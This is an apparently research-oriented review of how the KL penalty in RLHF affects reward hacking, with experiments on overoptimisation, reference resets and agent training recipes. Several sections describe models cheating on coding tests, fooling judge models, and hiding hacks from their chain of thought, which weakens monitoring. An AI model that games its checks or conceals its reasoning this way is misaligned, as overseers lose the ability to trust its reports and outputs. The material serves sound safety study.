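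If the algorithm rejects the answer, it tries again, and after $R$ rejections it gives no answer. When three models are equally likely to write an answer, the algorithm always accepts it. When one model gives an answer a probability of 1%, the other two give it one in 100 million, and $s$ is 2, the algorithm has about a three in a million chance of accepting it.

Under any definition of harm, the probability of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. This has the same form as a quantilizer's cost bound, with $R$ in place of $1/q$. The main practical difficulty is that even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the algorithm may refuse most of the time. The bound also covers only one prompt at a time, so risks can build up over repeated use.

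Consensus sampling works well against a hidden flaw in one model, such as a planted backdoor. It is less suited to the problem in the Mixtral experiment, because models trained on much the same web text may all assign some probability to a silent teacher staying silent, and consensus sampling then allows the behaviour the designer wants to exclude. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar limit for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), because some of these work on many models.

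Another option is to be cautious when estimating the reward instead of when predicting the human. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model so that it tends to underestimate rewards, then trains policies with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with the original reward model, but policies trained on the pessimistic one did better without it. If this worked for more capable systems, the accuracy of the reference model would matter much less. But the reward model would have to be pessimistic about every bad output a stronger policy might find, including kinds nobody had thought to train it on.

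## What the penalty does to reward hacking in experiments

Theorems about the KL penalty describe exact optima and worst cases, while experiments show what happens when researchers train real models with it. If a policy is learning to exploit its reward, the penalty could delay the hacking, prevent it however long training continues, or keep the text readable whether or not the policy is hacking. These effects are easy to confuse because all three make a training run look healthier.

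### From summaries to gibberish

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The reference model had learned to imitate summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Like Ziegler and colleagues, they wanted the KL penalty to keep the outputs varied and similar to those the reward model was trained on.

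This worked well at moderate divergence. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate people.

The researchers then trained policies with different values of β against an earlier reward model. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually they least liked the ones it scored highest.

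One of the posts came from a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. At a KL divergence of 0, the summary was a question about whether it was too late to become a "gymnaste". At 9 nats, the summary was fluent but oddly presented living in San Jose as a possible obstacle. At 260 nats (the paper calls this model "KL 250"), it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with swearing and a plea. Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent contained many of the same phrases. Over about 50 tokens, 260 nats is roughly 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under this model as under the reference model.

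Stiennon and colleagues note that even these summaries conveyed the rough gist of the posts. A strong penalty would have prevented both the bad style and the exploitation of the reward model, so the experiment cannot separate the penalty's effect on readability from its effect on hacking. It also cannot show whether the penalty did anything beyond limiting how far the policy moved.

Closeness to the imitative reference model was a poor guide to quality once training had improved the policy. When contractors compared two summaries from a trained model, they preferred the one with the higher probability under the reference model no more than half the time. The reward models' scores matched the contractors' choices 62% of the time.

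### The true score as divergence grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline more precisely by replacing the human judges with a model. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true utility. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score at any point.

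Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. According to the formulas, best-of-$n$ sampling loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their peaks were higher and came later.

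Independent errors with light tails would not cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in nearly all of its reinforcement learning runs. It tested the penalty separately, at several values of β, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same for every β. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but stopping an unpenalised run at the same divergence would have given the same score, so the paper compares the penalty's effect to early stopping.

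Penalised policies earned more proxy reward than unpenalised ones at the same divergence. This is expected, because the exponential formula gives the highest proxy reward obtainable at each level of divergence. But their gold scores were no higher, so all of the extra proxy reward was error.

In this setup, the penalty slowed over-optimisation and could halt it, but did not improve the trade-off between divergence and quality. Halting is useful, but a developer who cannot see the true score would find it as hard to choose β as to choose when to stop training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the penalty prevents "extreme overoptimization". That is consistent with these results if β is large enough.

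Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They could not explain why PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty. They also caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces a far larger divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement.

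*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4's judgements were used as the true score. DPO's objective already contains a KL penalty, so a penalty evidently does not rule out over-optimisation. Policies with smaller KL budgets also relied more on simple features such as answer length, which suggests that a tight budget can leave a policy with little except the crudest ways of raising its score.

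### Gains beyond early stopping

More recent experiments suggest that the penalty can sometimes do better than early stopping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared training with the penalty, training without it, and a method of their own in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

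Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. The argument for it is that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak in the proxy reward. Suppose two answers mean nearly the same thing but get very different scores. If true quality changes gradually with meaning, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a flat part of the reward surface produces fewer such pairs, so the proxy should be more accurate there. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, an assumption that text generation does not meet. The method also does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

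The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 models, in percentages. The first three rows show how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the model's answers to reference answers on general instructions. The remaining rows show accuracy on grade-school maths, where the reward came from either a fixed rule or a small language model acting as judge.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
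|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths, fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

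All the instruction runs used early stopping, so early stopping can't explain the penalty's advantage of 4 to 9 points over no penalty. This conflicts with Gao and colleagues' findings, although the two studies used different algorithms, models and judges.

The bottom row is the best evidence here that the penalty can prevent hacking, at least for the length of a run. Without the penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to fool the judge and its accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 55.5% with the penalty. With the more reliable fixed rule, the penalty did not improve accuracy, and it lowered the smaller model's by about 8 points. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for the maths tasks, so a better value might have narrowed the gap between the penalty and their method.

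### Resetting the reference

Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. On the Reddit summarisation task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, resets did much better than a fixed reference in three of four cases:

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
|---|---|---|
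| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

This is surprising, because on paper a reset only weakens the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every round multiplies an answer's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},$$

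which is what a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$ would produce. The researchers compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3. At the point where the formula predicts equal results, the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold score was considerably higher with resets. Lowering β gradually during training, with the original reference, captured only part of the benefit.

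They attribute the difference to the path training takes. After each reset, the gradient first grows and the reward rises quickly. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the policy settles on a flatter part of the reward surface, and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs falls. The next reset makes this policy the new reference, so the penalty then keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate. Weakening the penalty while keeping the original reference does not have this effect.

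Resets did not always help. On the instruction task, they beat a fixed reference by half a point for the smallest model but did slightly worse for the other two. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did best with the most accurate reward model, while gradient regularisation did better with less accurate ones.

These results weaken the idea that the penalty works by keeping a model close to human behaviour. On the summarisation task, the most useful reference kept moving away from the model that had imitated people. The penalty seems to have helped by stabilising the optimisation, and resetting the reference removes any overall limit on how far the trained model can diverge from the original.

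### A stricter first stage

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that staying close to the reference in one stage of training can lead to more reward hacking in the next. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference data with DPO, using β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on grade-school maths questions, using three small reward models to supply the proxy reward. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods when the proxy reward had grown more than accuracy, each relative to its starting value. It rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as β increased.

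The paper's explanation is that a stricter penalty (a higher β) makes a policy's answers less varied. The reward models then disagree more about those answers, and further training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement rose slightly with β, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the variety of the policies' outputs, measured by entropy, was almost identical at all three settings of β. The paper also claims to prove that a higher β reduces entropy, but its derivation shows that a higher β increases entropy.

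The evidence for the main result is also weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The researchers scaled the second-stage penalty by the same β, so they cannot attribute the outcome to the first stage alone. Their hacking measure is unstable. For the lowest β, the gap between the two relative scores fell to about −3 million at one point, which can happen only if a starting value was very close to zero. The paper raises a reasonable question about multi-stage training, but answering it would take more values of β and a fixed penalty in the second stage.

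### Harmful answers after training on maths

A penalty might also preserve safe behaviour that the reference model already has, such as refusing harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, examine this for training with verifiable rewards. They divide a model's possible answers into types, and assume that each type has a fixed probability $g$ of being correct and a fixed probability $s$ of being safe. Writing $w = e^{g/\beta}$, the exponential formula changes the average safety by exactly

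$$\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

If correctness and safety are independent under the reference model, the covariance is zero, so safety does not change. Otherwise the change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the optimal policy from the reference model.

This bound is often too loose to be useful. Safety runs from 0 to 1, so the bound excludes nothing once $\chi^2$ reaches 1. If every answer type either always passes or always fails, and β is very small, the optimal policy is the reference model restricted to passing answers. Then $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the reference model's pass rate. In that case, the bound excludes nothing for any task that the reference model passes half the time or less. The analysis also treats each prompt separately, but the practical worry is that training on maths will change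 how the same network responds to unrelated harmful requests.

Cho and colleagues compared how Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters answered 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. According to an automatic grader, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on maths or code, but rose by about 25 points in models that other developers had fine-tuned on worked solutions.

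On the largest set of prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after reinforcement learning. Large improvements in a maths model that had started at 63% helped to offset this in the average. The fine-tuned models had also learned much more than those trained by reinforcement learning. One fine-tuned model solved 60% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 16.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning and 13.3% for the model both started from. Some of the difference in safety may therefore reflect how much each model changed.

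The study provides little evidence about the penalty's effect, because it included no comparison run without the penalty. In the researchers' own training runs, β was 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.0001, a divergence of 10 nats subtracts a thousandth of the reward for one correct answer. The results are better evidence that maths rewards provide little incentive for harmful behaviour. The researchers also measured responses to harmful requests rather than reward hacking.

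### Ordinary reasoning, changed conduct

A KL penalty can make reward hacking harder to detect without preventing it. Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported this in June 2026 in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but monitoring works only if the reasoning reflects what the model then does.

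The researchers trained two open models, Olmo-3-32b and Qwen-2.5-32b, on programming problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them. The test environment had known weaknesses that a model could exploit to pass. The researchers described these weaknesses in the instructions and asked the model not to use them, but they rewarded it for passing the tests. They trained Olmo with three random seeds and Qwen with one, each with and without a KL penalty.

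The models learned to hack with or without the penalty, but the penalty consistently made their reasoning less faithful. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it does not match the output, as when a model hacks without having mentioned hacking. Olmo's reasoning was less faithful with the penalty in all three seeds. Qwen's was unfaithful about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

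The researchers' leading explanation is that the penalty suppresses descriptions of the hack. The reference model's reasoning usually describes an honest attempt at the problem, so the penalty discourages reasoning that mentions a hack. If the model can carry out the hack without writing about it first, mentioning it earns no extra reward. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training loss, but it could still have this effect because no reward offset it on the tokens that described the hack.

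An invented example shows how the text can stay ordinary while the conduct changes. Suppose the reference model reasons openly about an exploit in 1% of its answers, and then uses it half the time. In the other 99% its reasoning is ordinary, and it uses the exploit one time in 1,000. Here are two policies that always use the exploit, with their divergence in nats:

| Reasoning of the trained policy | Divergence in the reasoning | Divergence in the program | Total |
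|---|---|---|---|
| Always open about the exploit | 4.61 | 0.69 | 5.30 |
| Always ordinary | 0.01 | 6.91 | 6.92 |

The second policy's reasoning is almost indistinguishable from the reference model's, although the policy now cheats every time. As with the silent teacher in the Mixtral experiment, most of the divergence comes from one decisive change. At β = 0.02, the value in the UK study, the total penalties are only 0.11 and 0.14. A successful hack earned a reward of 4, so neither penalty would deter it.

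The open policy has the lower total penalty in this example, so the penalised objective alone does not explain why hacking became less visible. When the reward depends only on the program, the exact optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of open to silent hacks, which is about five to one here. Hacking likely became less visible because training software often applies the penalty to each token separately, so an unusual reasoning token gets no credit for making the later program less unusual. On the reasoning alone, the penalty is 4.61 nats for the open policy and almost zero for the silent one.

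Another result from UK AISI fits this account. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final program and not to the reasoning tokens, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. The rest must have other causes. For example, the models may have memorised the hacks, since the same three worked on nearly every problem.

In another run, the researchers kept the penalty but subtracted 0.5 from the reward when a judge found the reasoning unfaithful. This made the reasoning almost entirely faithful, though they worry that a model could learn to game such a judge. Models that hacked openly showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on separate tests. Open hacking may be easier to catch but more likely to spread to other behaviour.

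The researchers describe the work as a small set of follow-up experiments and are unsure how much it matters for leading AI systems. The hacks were easy, and the effect should disappear when a model has to work out a hack in writing, because the reward then favours reasoning that describes the hack. Leading developers' models may also have more faithful reasoning to begin with, and it is not public whether those developers use a KL penalty. The researchers recommend that any company claiming not to train on its models' reasoning disclose whether it uses a KL penalty, since the penalty also shapes the reasoning.

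## How training practice has used the penalty since 2017

RLHF inherited its KL penalty from research on generating melodies. In *Sequence Tutor*, presented at a conference in 2017, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network (an older kind of sequence model) to predict the next note in tunes from 30,000 songs. The tunes it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. The researchers therefore turned rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, into rewards and trained the network further by reinforcement learning.

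### From control theory to melodies

To preserve what the network had learned from real songs, they kept a frozen copy of it and maximised

$$\frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the usual penalised objective with β equal to $c$, which they set to 0.5. Excessive repetition fell to almost zero, and listeners clearly preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the musical rules alone drifted much further from the frozen copy. Its notes had a typical probability of about 1 in 38 under that copy. There were 38 actions to choose from, so by that measure the network was playing at random.

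Jaques and colleagues took the formula from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They wanted to retain what the network had learned, keep its outputs varied, and avoid relying fully on hand-written rewards, which are often incomplete. Unlike the alignment proposals, which treated human behaviour as the part of the system that people could trust, they did not assume that the data were safe. They wrote that data may contain hidden biases and that rewards could help to correct them.

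Their second experiment produced an early case of reward hacking. The network wrote chemical formulas for possible drugs and was rewarded for validity, ease of synthesis and other properties. It learned to score well by writing the single letter N or a long chain of carbon atoms. The researchers added penalties for formulas that were shorter, or had a longer run of carbon, than any in the training data. The final network still produced mostly simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network, and a KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit built from what the reference model already does often. The network's average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though that score was part of the reward.

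### What OpenAI wanted from the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following *Sequence Tutor*, which applied ideas from control theory to music generation, and a 2019 paper on dialogue, also led by Natasha Jaques. Stiennon and colleagues credited the dialogue paper, as did *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 review of the field. Ouyang and colleagues followed Stiennon's method to train ChatGPT's predecessor.

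Ziegler's team gave three reasons for the penalty. Stiennon's team dropped the one about coherent text, and Ouyang's team mentioned only the one about over-optimisation of the reward model. Neither these papers nor *Sequence Tutor* cites quantilizers or presents closeness to human behaviour as a limit on the harm a system can do.

A missing citation does not rule out influence. Paul Christiano, who had written about copycats and their safety, co-authored both the 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers, and Taylor had grouped KL divergence with quantilizers months before *Sequence Tutor* appeared. But Stiennon's team, who described their work as partly motivated by long-term concerns about misaligned AI, warned that a system imitating human drivers might be substantially less safe than one optimising human preferences. Ouyang's team did cite a MIRI paper on designing systems that accept correction, but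 only as an example of abstract theoretical research.

The two traditions most likely reached similar formulas separately. Researchers in both expected a proxy reward to become unreliable when a system optimised it too hard. The OpenAI papers treated this mainly as a problem of getting good text from an imperfect reward model.

An accident during Ziegler's experiments shows that a model can write fluent text and still behave badly. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers would have expected this alone to produce gibberish, but the training still pulled the model towards natural language, so it wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labellers' standard. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only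 when training had finished.

The penalty was also a poor way to preserve a model's skills. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, but this substantially reduced the reward and never fully restored performance on two question-answering tests. Mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning worked better, with little loss of reward. This extra training reduces the KL divergence in the other direction, which penalises the model for becoming less likely to produce text like its original training data.

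Replacing the fine-tuned reference model with the original GPT-3 also gave similar results. For this purpose, it made little difference whether the reference had learned from careful demonstrations or only from raw text, though it would matter a great deal if the reference were supposed to be a trusted policy.

### Holding the divergence at a target

Ziegler's team found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

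$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

Here $D_t$ is the measured KL divergence from the reference model, and clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 15 and β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1.02, giving 0.102. No single update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

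A target of this kind differs from a safety budget, which would only set an upper limit on the divergence. If the divergence is 5 nats, 5 below the target, the controller lowers β by 2%, which encourages further drift. The controller also reacts only after the divergence has moved, so the policy can exceed the target for a while. The controller was designed to make experiments comparable, and it does that well.

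Later practice mostly returned to a fixed β. DPO needs a fixed value from the start because, as Lambert explains, it moves directly towards the optimal policy for that value. Lambert notes in his lecture that the current version of TRL, a widely used training library, no longer includes the adaptive controller. Another library, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05 by default.

### Reasoning models without a penalty

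The larger change came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, a full recipe for training one. They started with GRPO and removed its standard KL penalty. They wrote that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, but that a model learning long reasoning may have to move a long way from where it began, so the restriction "is not necessary".

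This is an argument about what the model needs to learn, and the paper does not measure the effect of removing the penalty. In its table of improvements, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rises from 30% with basic GRPO to 50% with the full method, but the paper attributes the gains to other changes, such as discarding prompts that the model always or never solves. The result shows only that a successful recipe can do without the penalty.

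*DAPO* also removed the reward model, because reward models are prone to hacking. Instead, a rule scored each answer 1 if it was correct and −1 otherwise. To make checking reliable, the researchers had a language model rewrite the problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for example, the answer to the new problem was $a+b+c$. One of the main reasons for the penalty had been to keep a learned reward model within its valid range, and that reason no longer applied.

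Others soon copied the change. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to write very long answers, follows DAPO in leaving out the penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) restores a connection to the base model, but its aim is to stop the policy from losing the variety of the base model's answers. In one version, the new term for some of the prompts is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{\text{base}} + \pi)\right),$$

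which compares the base model with an even mixture of the base model and the trained policy.

This term can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. If training raises the probability of some behaviour from one in a million to one in two and leaves the model otherwise unchanged, the term is about 0.29 nats. The ordinary KL penalty would be about 6.2 nats for the same change. A developer could restore variety this way and still have almost no protection against new behaviour.

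### Agents in 2026

Some recipes for training agents, which use tools over many turns, have also dropped the penalty. One of Lambert's examples is *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model of the same name. *GLM-5* removes the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" when training on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools. For coding and search agents, the report describes a limit based on the probability each token had when the model generated it.

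Lambert's clearest evidence comes from TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. In tests, a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team chose the higher reward, set β to 0, and dealt with the instability in other ways. Instability grew when an episode had more than about 10 turns and was absent below 5.

Sources disagree about whether Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is trained with a KL penalty, so for now it is weak evidence of whether developers still use one. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference model. UK AISI writes that most leading open recipes, including those of Kimi and DeepSeek, have a KL-style penalty or a per-token term that is "essentially the same". They could both be right if Kimi's training penalises departure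 from the policy that generated the samples, which takes a similar formula but no fixed reference. The disagreement concerns one of the largest open systems, as *Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish whether or how they use the KL penalty, so there is even less evidence about their practice. Claims that the industry has abandoned the penalty apply only to open models and academic recipes.

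Developers who drop the penalty can still measure the divergence from the starting model. Lambert shows a run without the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the divergence rises and then fluctuates. He calls this pattern healthy. A very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model, so developers can still use the measurement to detect problems.

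### Limits that move with the policy

These recipes still limit each update by comparing the policy with the sampling policy, the version of the model that generated the current batch of answers. If the model moves too far from that version, estimates of which tokens to reinforce become unreliable.

*DAPO* clips the training objective so that, for each token in a well-rewarded answer, the objective stops improving once the token's probability exceeds 1.28 times its value under the sampling policy. The usual limit is 1.2 times, which held back rare tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 could rise to 1. The researchers raised the limit because they wanted the model to explore more unusual continuations. This conflicts with the aim of a quantilizer's ratio cap, which is to prevent rare actions from becoming common too easily.

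At the next step, the updated model becomes the new sampling policy, and the limit applies relative to that model. The table shows how far a token's probability could rise if it increased by the full factor of 1.28 at each step.

| Steps | Largest total factor | Token that began at 1% | Token that began at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28% | 0.000128% |
| 10 | 11.8 | 11.8% | 0.0012% |
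| 20 | 139 | 100% | 0.014% |
| 50 | 229,000 | 100% | 23% |

Real training seldom changes a token's probability so steadily, but the limit does not prevent it. The clip only removes the reward for going further, so other updates can still push the token past the limit. It also applies to each token separately, so a factor of 1.28 per token would allow a 1,000-token answer to become about $10^{107}$ times more likely in a single step.

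Much of the recent work on these limits addresses a software problem. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities even when they run the same model. *GLM-5* divides each token's probability in the training program by its probability in the generating program, and ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the training program and 0.1 in the other has a ratio of 3, so it contributes nothing to the update. Small inconsistencies can do serious damage. When one component of the GLM-5 model selected slightly different parts of the text from run to run, performance collapsed within a few steps.

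Long agent tasks make this worse. An episode may take 20 or more turns, and the model may have changed before the episode ends. Lambert says that drift from the sampling policy, rather than from the starting model, has therefore become the failure that matters most in practice.

He also describes DPPO, a method that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much in absolute terms, instead of using the ratio. This is more stable because ratios fluctuate wildly for rare tokens. But if a token's probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the ratio is 100 while the absolute change is only about 0.001. A limit on absolute change is therefore especially loose for the rare behaviour that a safety bound would need to restrain.

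One of the control methods that inspired Jaques and colleagues penalised departure from the previous iteration's policy. They replaced that moving policy with a fixed network because they wanted to preserve what that network had learned. Recipes that drop the fixed reference have returned to the older method of using a moving one, which stabilises each step but does not limit the total distance the policy can move.

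GLM-5's training does include a strong pull towards earlier models, but only at the end. After several rounds of reinforcement learning, the developers found that the model had lost some skills from earlier stages. They corrected this with a final stage that replaces the usual estimate of how good each token is with

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

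where the teacher is a checkpoint from an earlier stage. This is the per-token KL penalty with no other reward. Some of the teachers have already been through reinforcement learning, though, so the stage can restore a reward hack as faithfully as it restores a skill.

GLM-5's developers also brought human text back into training. They found that optimising only on model-written answers led to verbose and formulaic prose, so they added expert human answers as examples for the model to move towards. Their aim, like that of the early OpenAI teams, was to improve the text.

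### RL's Razor

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning may keep a model closer to its starting point than other kinds of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal named this tendency in *RL's Razor* (2026), which Lambert discusses in his lecture. They trained models on new tasks, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning on given answers, and measured how much earlier ability the models lost. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less and had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

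A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The researchers also tested whether the difference came from reinforcement learning's use of the model's own samples or from the way it lowers the probability of bad answers. The use of the model's own samples explained the whole difference, and lowering the probability of bad answers had no noticeable effect.

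A simple case suggests why. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Of all the policies that always solve it, the one closest to the original model in KL divergence keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest. Its divergence is $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning moves towards something like this policy, because it can reinforce only answers that the model already gives. A supervised dataset may instead teach a correct solution that the model would have written one time in a billion, and a policy that always writes that solution has a divergence of about 20.7 nats.

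Lambert cites related results by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on a visual navigation task with compass directions and tested it with "left" and "right" instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

This is useful for preserving a model's skills, but it is a poor substitute for a limit on harm. *RL's Razor* measures the divergence of the starting model from the trained one on the new task. Divergence in that direction registers behaviour the model has lost. If a harmful behaviour rises from one in a million to one in ten, and everything else shrinks in proportion, this divergence is only about 0.1 nats. The $R^2$ of 0.96 measures how well the divergence predicts forgetting, and a model can forget very little while learning something dangerous.

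The successful policy closest to the original model may be dishonest. Suppose a model passes a test honestly in 1% of its attempts and by cheating in 3%. The closest policy that always passes cheats three times out of four, at a divergence of 3.2 nats from the original model. Always passing honestly would require 4.6 nats. A preference for nearby policies therefore helps when honest work comes easily to the model, but encourages cheating when cheating is easier.

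The tendency also doesn't set a maximum. It describes where training usually ends up compared with another method, and a developer can always train for longer or on more tasks. The collapses in the TMax experiments happened with reinforcement learning too.

### Whether verifiable rewards make the penalty unnecessary

Lambert thinks the penalty matters less now because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This is a good argument because a reward model's score can keep rising as the text gets worse, whereas a pass/fail check gives no extra reward once an answer has passed. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues also support it, since the penalty did not improve accuracy when a fixed rule checked the maths answers.

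However, a check can have a flaw that models learn to exploit fully during training, as happened when UK AISI's models learned to cheat on programming tests. The experiment's conditions favoured cheating, but the loopholes were realistic. UK AISI notes that the loopholes came from environments Anthropic had used to train its production models, and cites another 2026 study in which Claude found exploits that an environment's designers had not anticipated.

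UK AISI also tested whether three existing models could find known exploits in several sets of tasks without writing out any reasoning. The models almost always could. One was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so this ability does not require a leading system.

The safety of a verifiable reward therefore depends on the task. Comparing a whole number with a known answer leaves little room for cheating, although a model can still reach the right number through bad reasoning. A coding agent that can edit files and run programs has many more ways to pass the check without doing the work. Lambert's view is convincing for the mathematics in DAPO, but much less so for the agents whose training has most recently dropped the penalty.

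Some pass/fail rewards also depend on a model's judgement. *GLM-5* uses pass/fail rewards for its reasoning tasks, but for some of these tasks a judge model may decide whether an answer passes. Any such judge is presumably much stronger than the one a small model learned to fool in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, but a pass/fail format does not by itself make a judge hard to fool.

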